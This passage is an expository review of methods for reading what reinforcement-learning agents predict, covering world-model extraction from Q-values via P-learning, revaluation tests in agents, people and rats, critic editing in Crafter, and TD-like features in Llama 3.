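With only fragments of the records, the GVFs lost little accuracy, while direct learning became far less accurate. With complete records, an older method that first estimates an overall health index did slightly better on the simplest engines, with an error of 0.211. Yan and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the test engines, so all the reported errors may be somewhat too low.

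Discounting makes some of the outputs harder to interpret. For the jet engines, Yan and colleagues used γ = 0.995 to predict both the cause of failure and the remaining life. Suppose an engine is equally likely to fail from one fault after 50 cycles or from another after 200. Discounting gives more weight to the earlier failure, so when the two scores are rescaled to add up to 1, the first fault gets 68% instead of 50%. The predicted remaining life is also too low. Yan and colleagues convert the discounted prediction back into cycles as if the failure time were certain, which gives about 111 cycles when the true average is 125. They describe both effects and say that the calibration of the failure probabilities needs further study.

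C-MAPSS has no labels showing which of the two faults each engine had, so Yan and colleagues sorted the engines into two groups by the shape of their sensor curves and treated the groups as the failure modes. With 10% of the fragments, the GVFs had an F1 score of 0.90 for the engines with two faults and one operating condition, compared with 0.72 for direct learning. The score measures agreement with the groups, so it would be just as high if the groups did not match the faults.

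## Recovering the agent's model of the world from its values

An agent's predictions depend on its policy and on where each action leads. An engineer who has the predictions and the policy can sometimes infer where the actions lead, and so recover a world model from an agent that never stored one. This could show, for example, that a robot learned its values while a certain gate was open. Whether this inference works depends mostly on how many different signals the agent predicts.

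### Different worlds with the same values

Suppose the only reward in a maze is at the exit and every move has a certain outcome. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* that the best possible value of a cell is then γᵈ, where d is the length of the shortest path to the exit. With γ = 0.5, two cells that are both three steps from the exit have a value of 0.125. If a move's Q-value shows that it leads to a cell worth 0.125, the move could lead to either cell, because a model with either destination gives exactly the same values.

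*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines value equivalence relative to a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions of the state. Two models are value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. A Bellman update takes a function v and computes, for each state, the expected reward under the policy plus γ times the expected v of the next state.

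Grimm sees value equivalence as useful for planning, because an agent's model only needs to be right about things that affect values, so a simpler model will do. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models trained this way can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. Value equivalence is an obstacle for someone trying to find out what an agent has learned about the world, but Grimm also shows that the set of equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only a perfect model of the environment is left.

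The two corridor robots show the same ambiguity without a maze. Suppose a robot has a single action, "drive on", and its owner knows only that the corridor has a value of 1. That value is equally consistent with the first robot's probabilities for the outcomes of driving on and with those of the second robot, which never falls but sometimes switches itself off.

### Inverting a successor representation

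An SR contains one prediction for every state, which is enough to remove the ambiguity. Since M = (I − γP)⁻¹, the inverse of M is I − γP, and therefore

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

For the first corridor robot, the corridor row of M is (1.25, 0.25, 0.125), and the corridor row of M⁻¹ is (0.8, −0.2, −0.1). Subtracting the M⁻¹ row from (1, 0, 0) and dividing by 0.5 gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the true chances of staying, docking and falling.

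The formula needs an accurate M. If the robot's estimate for the dock is 0.30 instead of 0.25, the recovered chance of docking is 0.48 and the row of probabilities adds up to 1.08, so the engineer can at least see that something is wrong. Early in learning, the results can be much stranger. After one step in the corridor and one docking, the robot that started with a row of zeros had the row (0.19, 0.05, 0). Inverting it gives a "probability" of −8.5 for staying in the corridor, which means no possible world has that SR.

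A finished SR can still be wrong, and inverting it is then more informative. The robot trained on ten stored steps, four in which it stayed in the corridor and six in which it docked, learned the row (1.25, 0.375, 0). Inverting this gives (0.4, 0.6, 0), the proportions in its training data. Inversion therefore recovers the model implied by the robot's predictions, which matches the real corridor only if those predictions are correct.

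If a program starts counting visits at the next step, its matrix N must first be converted to M = I + γN.

The recovered P describes the world under one policy. A row of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) fits a robot whose only action has three random outcomes. It also fits a robot that can choose between staying, docking and driving to the stairs, and picks them with those probabilities. The owner of the second robot could prevent every fall by changing the policy, but the owner of the first could not. To separate the robot's choices from the world's randomness, the SR needs a row M(s, a, ·) for each action. The outcomes of an action are then

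P(· | s, a) = (M(s, a, ·) − 1ₛ) M⁻¹ / γ

where 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for the present state and zeros elsewhere. For the choosing robot, the row for staying is (1.625, 0.125, 0.0625), and the formula gives (1, 0, 0), which means that staying always keeps the robot where it is.

### P-learning

Letcher and colleagues extend this inversion to agents that have learned Q-values for several reward functions, which they call goals. In the language of GVFs, each goal is a cumulant. They count a reward when the agent arrives in a state. For a goal g and a next state s′, let M(g, s′) be the reward for arriving in s′ plus γ times the value of continuing from there. The Bellman equation is then

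Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(g, s′)

with the sum running over all next states. The agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward functions determine everything in this equation except P. Each goal contributes one equation, and together they form a linear system for each state and action:

MP = Q

If each goal is to reach a single state and the agent follows the same policy for every goal, this M is the SR with its rows and columns swapped.

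For the corridor and the robot's ordinary reward, M has a single row. Its entries for the corridor, the dock, the stairs and being switched off are (1, 8, −8, 0), and the Q-value of driving on is 2 when rewards count on arrival. The equation is therefore

p(corridor) + 8 p(dock) − 8 p(stairs) = 2

Both models of the corridor satisfy it, and so do many others.

To solve such systems, Letcher and colleagues introduce P-learning, which they describe as the inverse of Q-learning. P-learning holds the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate world model until it satisfies the Bellman equation, whereas Q-learning adjusts the values to satisfy that equation in a given world. The program samples a goal, a state and an action, uses the candidate model to generate a next state, and computes the temporal-difference error from the agent's fixed Q-values. It then changes the model to reduce the squared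 average error. Each update needs two independently generated next states, and the candidate model supplies both. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a second sample would require returning to the same state in the real world.

With tables, the update for one state and action is

P ← P − α Mᵀ(MP − Q)

Letcher and colleagues prove that, if the step size α is small enough, this converges to

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

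where P₀ is the starting guess and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The first term is what the Q-values determine. The second is whatever remains of the starting guess, and it disappears if the columns of M are linearly independent.

In the corridor with one goal, P-learning keeps much of its starting guess. Starting from a probability of 0.25 for each of the four outcomes, it ends at about (0.264, 0.359, 0.141, 0.25), which reproduces the Q-value of 2 exactly. The 0.25 for switching off is unchanged because the Q-value contains no information about it. The four numbers add up to 1.014, so they aren't valid probabilities. Letcher and colleagues describe a version that keeps the probabilities valid, but those probabilities can still be arbitrary. An engineer can find the arbitrary ones by running P-learning from several starting guesses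 and checking which results change.

### How many goals are enough

Suppose the corridor robot also has a GVF for falls, with a reward of 1 for arriving on the stairs. It adds the equation

0.125 p(corridor) + p(stairs) = 0.25

which rules out the model without falls. But the probabilities (0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) still satisfy both equations. A GVF for docking would add nothing, because the robot's ordinary reward and the reward for falls already determine it. A GVF for switching off would help. Its equation gives p(switched off) = 0, and since the probabilities add up to 1, only (0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0) remains.

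Letcher and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite worlds with random outcomes. The goals must span the states, meaning there are at least as many independent reward functions as states. One goal per state is enough. The values then determine a unique model for almost every policy and, for any given policy, at all but finitely many discount factors. Exceptions can arise when the agent follows different policies for different goals, but not when it follows one policy for all goals that span the states. In one example with three states, the method fails only at the discount factor γ = 1/√2.

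Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states, as with a robot that moves to a neighbouring position. For almost all reward functions, if an action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 goals are enough when the engineer knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 when the engineer doesn't.

In a deterministic finite world, a single goal is enough to recover the agent's model for almost all reward functions. The engineer looks for the state s′ whose entry M(g, s′) equals the Q-value of the action, which works as long as no two states have the same entry. The maze is an exception, because its reward is 0 in every cell except the exit. Adding a small random number to each cell's reward breaks the ties.

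With a single goal, the Q-values must be very accurate, though. Let Δ be the smallest difference between the entries of any two states, and m the number of actions. The proof guarantees the right answer if every Q-value is accurate to within Δ / (2(1 + γm)). (The published theorem multiplies by 1 + γm instead of dividing, which would contradict its statement that no method can cope with errors of Δ/2.) With four actions and γ = 0.99, the permitted error is about a tenth of Δ. If the entries of 68 states all lie between 0 and 1, Δ is at most 1/67, so the Q-values must be accurate to about 0.0015. More goals usually make the states easier to tell apart.

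In continuous worlds, the goals generally have to cover a region of the state space, although a finite number can be enough if the world is deterministic and the rewards are smooth. For continuous worlds with random outcomes, Letcher and colleagues have proofs only for agents that follow one policy for all goals.

### One reward at every horizon

Letcher and colleagues prove that predicting the same signal under many policies and horizons doesn't, in general, make up for having few signals. For any number of states from four upwards, there are worlds whose model can't be determined from the exact Q-values of any single reward function, even if those values are known for every policy and every discount factor.

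The corridor shows why. Suppose the robot has a 0.4 chance of staying in the corridor, 0.4 of reaching the dock, 0.2 of falling down the stairs and 0 of being switched off. Moving 0.1 from the dock and 0.1 from the stairs to being switched off changes these chances to (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2). The robot loses 0.8 in expected docking reward and saves 0.8 in expected penalties. Its chance of staying in the corridor is unchanged, so the expected reward at every later step is unchanged too. The corridor therefore has the same value in both worlds at any discount factor. Moving another 0.1 from each gives the corridor in which the robot never falls.

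Splitting the value by time doesn't help either. A reward's value at every discount factor determines its expected amount at each future step, and vice versa. These corridors have the same expected reward at each step, so a vector like the one Towers and colleagues learned would also be the same.

For a family of GVFs, this means the variety of cumulants matters more than the number of predictions. Modayil and colleagues' robot learned 2,160 predictions from 540 signals at four horizons each, and the extra horizons can't replace missing signals. A Tug of War agent with 17 GVFs has at most 17 equations for each state and action, far too few for a model of the whole game unless each action has only a few possible outcomes. The proof assumes constant discount factors, so it doesn't cover a GVF with a terminal reward on the stairs, which is effectively a GVF for a new signal and can separate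 the corridors.

### Models extracted from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested their method on agents trained with a deep version of Q-learning. FourRooms is a gridworld with 68 open cells in four connected rooms. In its windy version, the agent moves in the chosen direction half the time and is turned 90 degrees to one side or the other otherwise. In the teleporting version, four cells send the agent to a random cell in the diagonally opposite room. Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, and MountainCar is a car that must build up speed to get out of a valley. The errors in the table are normalised squared errors, where 0 is perfect.

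| World | Training goals | Result | Assumptions built into the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, deterministic | 1 | Model error of 0 | Moves are deterministic; the reward contains random noise |
| FourRooms, windy | 4 | Return within about 1% of the best on new goals | A move ends in the same cell or one of its four neighbours |
| FourRooms, teleporting | 20 | Return within about 0.1% of the best on new goals | Probabilities are valid |
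| Reacher | 4 | Model error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Moves are deterministic; the starting model predicts almost no change |
| MountainCar | 4 | Model error of 6.7 × 10⁻³ | Moves are deterministic; the starting model predicts almost no change |

The returns on new goals come from policies that the researchers computed inside the extracted models and then tried in the real environment.

The teleporting result is better than the theory guarantees, since the general theorem requires 68 goals. But only 16 of the 272 combinations of cell and action teleport the agent, and each of the others has a single certain outcome, which is much easier to identify. A policy can also have a nearly perfect return when the model is wrong about places the policy avoids, so an engineer who cares about the teleporting cells should check their probabilities directly.

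The Reacher agent learned to move its fingertip to four positions. Its Q-values were poor, with an error of 0.57, but the model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of 0.00012. Policies computed in this model were close to optimal for reaching a more distant position, a particular pair of joint angles or a pair of joint speeds, although no training reward had depended on speed. Letcher and colleagues also trained agents with 42 network sizes. The models extracted from agents with higher returns were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

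The correlation is impressive, but part of the accuracy may come from the extraction method. The extracted model for Reacher and MountainCar is a network that predicts the change from the current state, and before training it predicts almost no change. This is already a reasonable guess for an arm or a car over one short time step, so the error of a model that always predicts no change would be a useful baseline.

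In MountainCar, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. They conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. That may be so, but the models' shared errors could also come from P-learning, the extraction method, which used the same kind of network and settings both times. To find out, one could train an agent in a version of MountainCar with stronger gravity. If P-learning then recovered the stronger gravity, the model would have to come from the agent's values.

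### What a tie leaves open

These results are consistent with the theorem in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that no general method can recover an agent's expected visits from its finished Q-values. The counterexample in that proof depends on a tie between two equally good routes. P-learning also receives the agent's policy as an input, and the policy specifies which route the agent takes, which the Q-values alone do not.

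The engineer must still find out where each turn leads. If the left and right passages are equally far from the dock, a reward for docking can't distinguish them, but a second cumulant that responds to only one passage can. With both the policy and the model, the engineer can compute the expected visits. If the policy is "take the action with the highest Q-value", the engineer must also learn how the program breaks ties.

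### Recovering a model from choices alone

Some agents have no Q-values, and others have Q-values that their developers keep private. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent's choices can be enough to recover its model of the world if the agent is good at achieving a wide range of goals.

The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose an engineer wants to know how likely the corridor robot is to fall when it drives on, and somebody returns it to its starting place after every docking or fall. The engineer gives the robot the goal of either pressing button A and then falling at most k times in the next ten attempts, or pressing button B and then falling more than k times. With a true chance of 0.2 per attempt, the probability of at most one fall is 0.38, and the probability of at most two is 0.68. A robot that always picks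 the likelier bet presses B for k = 1 and A for k = 2. The engineer can infer from this switch that the chance of a fall is between about 0.16 and 0.26. More attempts narrow the range.

The theorem assumes the following:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and observes the state fully.
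- The agent's choices are deterministic.
- For every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The error in a recovered probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A hundred attempts correspond to a depth of n = 201. For an optimal agent, the error for a probability of 0.2 is at most 0.04. For a probability of 0.001, the bound is about 0.003, or about three times the probability. An agent can therefore be very good at these goals and still treat a rare fall as impossible.

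Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not have learned any transition probabilities, so nobody can infer anything about them from its policy, even if that policy is optimal. In an experiment with a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, their method worked better than the theorem guarantees. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless, but the average error of the recovered models still fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

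*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents whose choices can be random, provided that δ is below ½. The limit makes sense because an agent that chose its button by tossing a coin would win at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at and covers worlds that the agent observes only in part.

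An engineer who has the Q-values will usually find P-learning more practical, because it works with ordinary goals such as reaching a place. It doesn't need goals about how often something happens, such as falling down the stairs at most twice in ten attempts, which few robots accept.

### Memory when part of the world is hidden

If an agent can't see everything that matters, its current observation isn't enough to predict what will happen next, so it has to remember what it has seen. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that could be in any of several versions of a world and aren't told which.

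The first theorem applies to two versions of the environment that look the same at some point but require different actions there. If an agent is close to optimal in both, its memory at that point must differ between them. For each version, let ε be how far the agent falls short of the best value, ρ the chance that it reaches the point, t the time when it does, γ the discount factor and g the value lost by a wrong action there. The two distributions of memory states can overlap by at most the sum of ε/(ργᵗg) over the two versions. If this term is 0.1 for each version, the distributions can overlap by at most 20%.

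Their second theorem shows that a decoder can estimate the next-state probabilities from the memory if the memory contains enough information to predict the values of a set of test goals, each of which depends only on the next state. The decoder's error, measured by the distinctions that the test goals can make, is at most twice the error of the value predictions plus twice the error from having too few test goals. As in P-learning, the variety of goals limits how much of the model anyone can recover.

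Yamin and colleagues illustrate both theorems in ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a fork and the agent has to go up or down to reach its goal. In half the episodes, the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory reached the goal in 19% of episodes, fewer than the 50% it would reach by sticking to one guess. Agents with memory reached it in 75% to 88%. On a first visit to the fork, nobody could tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On later visits, a simple classifier using that state classified the controls correctly in at least 97% of cases for the agents with memory and in half for the agent without.

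Decoding the outcome of a move was harder. For an agent with a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of past observations, the decoder's error at the fork was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For a similar agent that also remembered its actions, the error was 28%, compared with 48%. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

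The experiment doesn't quite meet the conditions of the first theorem. Nothing in the corridor reveals whether the controls are swapped, so every agent has to guess on its first visit to the fork. As a result, no agent can be close enough to optimal in both versions for the theorem to apply. The separation on later visits is still good evidence that the agents remember what they discovered.

### Extracting a model and using one

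The chart of distances between cities in a road atlas contains enough information to draw a map of the cities, but someone who looks up a distance in the chart doesn't need the map and may never have drawn it. Similarly, an agent's Q-values may determine a world model, but the agent chooses its actions by comparing those values, so it doesn't need the model and may never have built one.

Finding a unique model is weak evidence that an agent believes anything. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost any table of Q-values, even one filled with random numbers, has exactly one best-fitting model if there are at least as many goals as states. That model may contain impossible probabilities, like the −8.5 from the corridor robot's unfinished SR. Only a close match between the extracted model and an actual environment, such as the one the agent trained in, shows that the values carry information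 about that environment.

A close match still doesn't show that the agent uses the model. The Reacher agent acted on Q-values with an error of 0.57, while the model extracted from them was almost perfect. An agent that planned well with such a model would have had much better Q-values. The good performance on new goals came from a planning algorithm that the researchers ran inside the extracted model. The agent itself had no Q-values for reaching a given speed and no way to compute them. Letcher and colleagues write of hidden generalisation capabilities, which is fair if it means that somebody else can build a more general agent from this one's values.

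The extracted model is much more accurate than the agent's values partly because P-learning depends on how the values of neighbouring states fit together, and errors that the states share largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.5 to every Q-value changes the two sides of the Bellman equation by 0.5 and 0.495, so the difference between them changes by only 0.005. The extraction also uses information that the Q-values lack, including the reward functions and the assumption that moves are deterministic. An accurate extracted model therefore doesn't show that the agent's values are accurate.

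Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a policy encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent plans with the model or knows what is in it. They also distinguish the true dynamics of the world from the agent's own picture of them. Their method recovers the true dynamics if the agent is good at its goals in the real world. If the agent instead acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the method recovers that model. But this second reading assumes that the agent has a model, so the result can't be used to prove that it has one.

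If the corridor robot trained without any falls bet according to its training data, it would always bet on no falls, and the method would return a probability of 0 for the stairs. That result would accurately reflect what the robot had learned, even though it would be wrong about the corridor. An engineer could detect the error only by comparing the result with records of real falls.

ForkWorld gives somewhat stronger evidence that an agent uses at least one fact in its memory, namely whether the controls are normal or swapped. The agent acts through its memory, so it can take different actions in the two versions only if its memory differs. A successful agent's actions therefore have to depend on which version it is in. They need not depend on the decoder's predictions of the next position, which the agent may never compute.

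To find out whether an agent uses a model, an engineer can change the network's internal state and see whether the agent's actions change to match, or change the world and watch how quickly the agent adapts. Suppose a robot bumps once into a new gate across the stairs. If it plans with a world model, it can immediately take the gate into account in every place from which it might drive to the stairs, whereas a robot that relies on stored values has to relearn them from experience, one place at a time.

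## Testing an agent that was not built with separate predictions

A standard trained agent outputs one value for each state or action, or just an action, so there is no list of predictions to read. With an animal, researchers have only its behaviour and what they can record from its brain. An engineer can still learn a good deal about what a trained agent predicts by changing its environment after training and observing which changes it adapts to. The engineer can also edit the states the agent observes, or examine its activations, the numbers that the units of its network produce for a given input.

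### Changing the rewards or the doors

Suppose an agent has learned two routes. One leads from room 1 through room 3 to room 5, which has a reward of 8. The other leads from room 2 through room 4 to room 6, which has a reward of 4. With a discount factor of 0.5, room 1 has a value of 0.25 × 8 = 2 and room 2 has a value of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the agent picks room 1 if it can choose where to start.

The tester now makes one of two changes and lets the agent discover it only by starting from rooms 3 and 4. In a reward revaluation, the tester swaps the rewards in rooms 5 and 6. In a transition revaluation, the rewards stay where they are and the tester swaps the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Room 2 is the better start after either change. The agent then chooses between rooms 1 and 2 again, without having walked the full route from either room since the change.

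A plain value learner corrects the values of the later rooms, but it updates rooms 1 and 2 only when it steps out of them, so it still picks room 1. An SR learner has an entry of 0.25 for room 5 in its row for room 1. After the reward swap, it multiplies this entry by the new reward and gets the right answer. After the door swap, it corrects its rows for rooms 3 and 4, but its row for room 1 still has the old entry for room 5. A planner with a world model works through the steps and gets the right answer after both swaps.

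| Agent | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the reward swap | Choice | Values after the door swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value learner | 2 and 1 | Room 1 (wrong) | 2 and 1 | Room 1 (wrong) |
| SR learner | 1 and 2 | Room 2 | 2 and 1 | Room 1 (wrong) |
| Planner | 1 and 2 | Room 2 | 1 and 2 | Room 2 |

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated tests like these in mazes and added a third, policy revaluation. The agent first learns to collect a reward from two starting points. It then finds a larger reward in a corner that its usual route leads away from. At the start of that route, its SR predicts almost no visits to the corner, so the new reward barely affects the starting point's value.

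| Algorithm | New reward after random exploration | Blocked path | Larger reward off the usual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain values with one step of lookahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR learned from experience | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR recomputed from a transition model and the old policy | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Plain values with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |

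Replay means using the time between decisions to learn again from stored steps. In the example, after the value of room 3 has changed, replaying the step from room 1 to room 3 also corrects the value of room 1. Without enough replay, the SR algorithm in the fourth row passes only the first test, and the value learner in the last row passes none.

Russek and colleagues found no parameter settings that made a failing algorithm pass, but some settings made a passing algorithm fail. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure. An agent that handles the door swap can't be relying only on a stored SR, but one that fails might be a planner that hasn't properly learned about the new doors.

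An engineer who uses these tests on a deep Q-network should first switch off its replay, because replay alone may let the agent pass. In a neural network, an update for room 3 can also shift the output for room 1, so the agent may pass by accident. Repeating the test with different rooms and rewards would show whether this had happened. Unlike a psychologist, the engineer can also make two copies of the same trained agent and test each with a different change.

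### Revaluation tests with people

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes a test of this kind that Momennejad and colleagues gave people in 2017. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, with a different reward after each sequence. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and chose between the two starting stimuli. They did well above chance but far from perfectly after both changes, and slightly better after the reward change.

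A mixture of planning and plain values doesn't predict the small difference. Suppose people plan on a share p of their choices and otherwise use old values. Ignoring lucky guesses, they succeed with probability p after either a reward change or a transition change. If they use an SR on a further share q, they succeed with probability p + q after a reward change but only p after a transition change. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine planning with an SR.

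However, other mechanisms can produce the same difference. Giallanza and colleagues simulated a network that stores individual experiences with their context and makes predictions from the most similar ones. It reproduced people's pattern of choices without a stored SR. A planner could also do better after a reward change than after a transition change if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions.

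*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants learned the best of four paths through ten states in a virtual bar or apartment. After 24 trials, they spent nine trials in the later states, where something had changed, and then chose from the start again. The conditions included reward changes, transition changes, policy revaluation, and a new reward in a place that people had often passed through without ever finding one.

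Standard planning, plain values and mixtures of the two couldn't explain the choices. A planner that learned faster about rewards than about transitions remained a possible explanation, but Musial and colleagues favour an SR for a random policy, perhaps limited to states with rewards. Such an SR predicts where someone would go by choosing at random, so it still covers places the person has learned to avoid. It can therefore adjust to new rewards off the usual route, but not to changed transitions. A planner slow to learn about transitions would behave in much the same way, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from choices alone. High-risk drinkers didn't use the SR-like strategy more than others, as the researchers had expected. Both groups seemed to use it less in the bar.

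Musial and colleagues also simulated their own test and found that an SR agent showed the expected pattern only if it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed every kind of revaluation. Anyone designing such a test should first run known algorithms through it, because the simple predictions may not hold in a particular maze. Which part of the agent uses the SR also matters. In *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* (2025), how agents adjusted when rewards were reversed depended on whether the SR fed into the critic, which estimates values, or the actor, which chooses actions.

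### Place cells and locked doors

Some neuroscientists have looked for an SR in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when an animal is in a particular place. The usual account is that these cells map the animal's current location. On the predictive account, a cell's firing rate reflects the discounted number of future visits the animal expects to make to the cell's place, so the cell's firing across a maze corresponds to one column of M.

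The predictive account explains some otherwise puzzling observations. When a rat repeatedly runs along a track in one direction, its place cells start to fire earlier, before the rat reaches the place each cell represents. An SR shifts in the same way, because a rat that always runs to the right can expect to reach a place while it is still to the left of it. Place cells near a new barrier also change their firing, as this account implies if the barrier changes where the rat will go next. But they may instead be responding to the barrier as a new wall.

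Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, separated these explanations with four identical boxes connected by swinging doors, which they could lock in one or both directions without changing the shape of the boxes. Five rats learned which doors were locked and pushed on them much less, but their place cells kept firing as before. When the researchers locked a door in both directions, only about one cell in twenty changed in a way that fitted the new connections, no more than between two sessions with identical doors. Of the 56 cells that fired near a door locked in this way, 3 changed to fit the new connections.

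This is strong evidence against the simplest predictive account, because the rats clearly knew about the doors. A defender could reply that the main analysis covered periods when the rats were searching for food inside a box. If a rat rarely uses a door during those periods, locking it hardly changes the places the rat expects to visit. The prediction may also be in a different part of the brain. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026) simulated successor features computed from place cells and found that they behaved like cells in the subiculum, next to the hippocampus. The simulated features responded to boundaries, stayed mostly stable when the place cells changed, and developed a second field on the other side of a new barrier. If the brain computes the SR downstream of place cells in this way, the place cells needn't respond to a locked door.

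### Editing what a value network sees

Revaluation requires an agent that is still learning. An engineer with a finished value network can instead change one item in a state and see how the value changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent trained in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond. It also gets 0.1 for each point of health it regains and loses 0.1 for each point it loses. Naderi and colleagues tested the critic of this actor-critic agent after 10 billion steps of training.

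The method starts with a rule of the game, such as needing an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The tester takes a recorded state and makes four versions of it, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. If the critic has learned the rule, it should give the highest value to the version with both. The success rate is the share of recorded states in which this ordering holds.

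| What the researchers changed | Expected ordering | States | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe or unripe plant | Higher value if ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Visible water, thirst and health | Water adds most when the agent is thirsty and unhealthy | 9,473 | 82.3% |
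| Visible cows, hunger and health | Cows add most when the agent is hungry and unhealthy | 9,692 | 83.2% |

A random ranking of states would be correct in 25% of cases for the diamond and 50% for the plant, so all these rates are well above chance. The orderings also became more reliable during training as the agent got better at the corresponding tasks.

The edits also showed that the critic, which has no memory of which rewards the agent has already collected, seems to use the inventory as a substitute. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of an early and a late state from the same episode. In 89% of 10,000 pairs, both states had a lower value with the late inventory. This is sensible, since a player with many tools has few first-time rewards left, but it can hide other knowledge. For example, a wood pickaxe lets the agent collect stone, yet the critic usually gives a state with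 stone a lower value if the agent has the pickaxe. The critic may therefore have learned a rule even if it ranks the states in the wrong order.

### What a correct ordering leaves open

The diamond ordering is weaker evidence for the rule than its success rate suggests. Suppose a critic simply adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe. Its values for the four versions are 0.7 with both, 0.5 with only the diamond, 0.2 with only the pickaxe and 0 with neither. It passes the test, even though it values a diamond just as highly when the agent can't collect it. A better test is whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it:

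V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(pickaxe) > V(diamond) − V(neither)

The adding critic fails this test because both sides are 0.5. The inventory result showed that extra tools usually lower the value, which makes such a critic less likely, but they may not lower it when the agent is standing in front of a diamond. The tests with water and cows already compare differences in value, so they are better evidence that the critic combines several facts.

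The choice of states also limits the result. All the diamond states come from the moment before the agent collected its first diamond of the episode. The result therefore shows that the critic recognises a reward one action away, but gives little evidence about whether it can recognise a distant diamond as reachable. Naderi and colleagues note as a further limitation that they replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can also mine.

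Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the critic contains a world model that predicts next states. The critic could have learned that a certain view is usually followed by a reward, and many different world models would give the same values (value equivalence). A correct ordering also doesn't show how the agent acts, because the trained actor chooses actions without the critic.

### An agent that walked into lava

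Naderi and colleagues found that 69% of the 10,000 episodes ended with the agent entering lava. Among episodes in which it had collected a diamond, the figure was 78%. Lava kills the agent at once but carries no penalty, whereas an agent that slowly starves loses 0.1 for every point of health. Even if the agent recovers, discounting leaves it with a small net loss. With its discount factor of 0.99, losing a point now and regaining it ten steps later changes the return by −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once few achievements are left, ending the episode can therefore be the best policy under these rewards.

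The states just before the agent entered the lava fit this explanation. In 99% of them, its food, water or energy was at two or less out of nine, and in 72% the critic's value was negative. But the critic estimates value under the agent's own policy, which is about to end the episode, so the negative values don't show how much reward the agent would have received by staying out of the lava.

Retraining gave better evidence. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including in lava. It stopped ending episodes this way and became significantly better at the two hardest tasks, collecting diamonds and eating plants. The original agent had collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes. The comparison used one training run for each agent, but the change in behaviour is what we would expect if the explanation is right. Counting how episodes ended would have been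 enough to discover the problem, but the value estimates helped to explain it.

### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

A network that outputs only values may still contain more detailed predictions in its activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictions in Llama 3 70B, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text. The model can learn a simple task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and the researchers asked whether it does so with something like temporal-difference learning.

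They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared each feature with the quantities that an ordinary reinforcement-learning program computed from the same experiences.

In the first task, Llama made two left-or-right choices per episode and received a reward after the second. It played 30 episodes in each of 100 runs and usually did much better than chance. Q-learning described its choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. One feature, in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. Setting this feature to zero made Llama earn less and behave less like a Q-learning agent. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation didn't make Llama's behaviour less like Q-learning.

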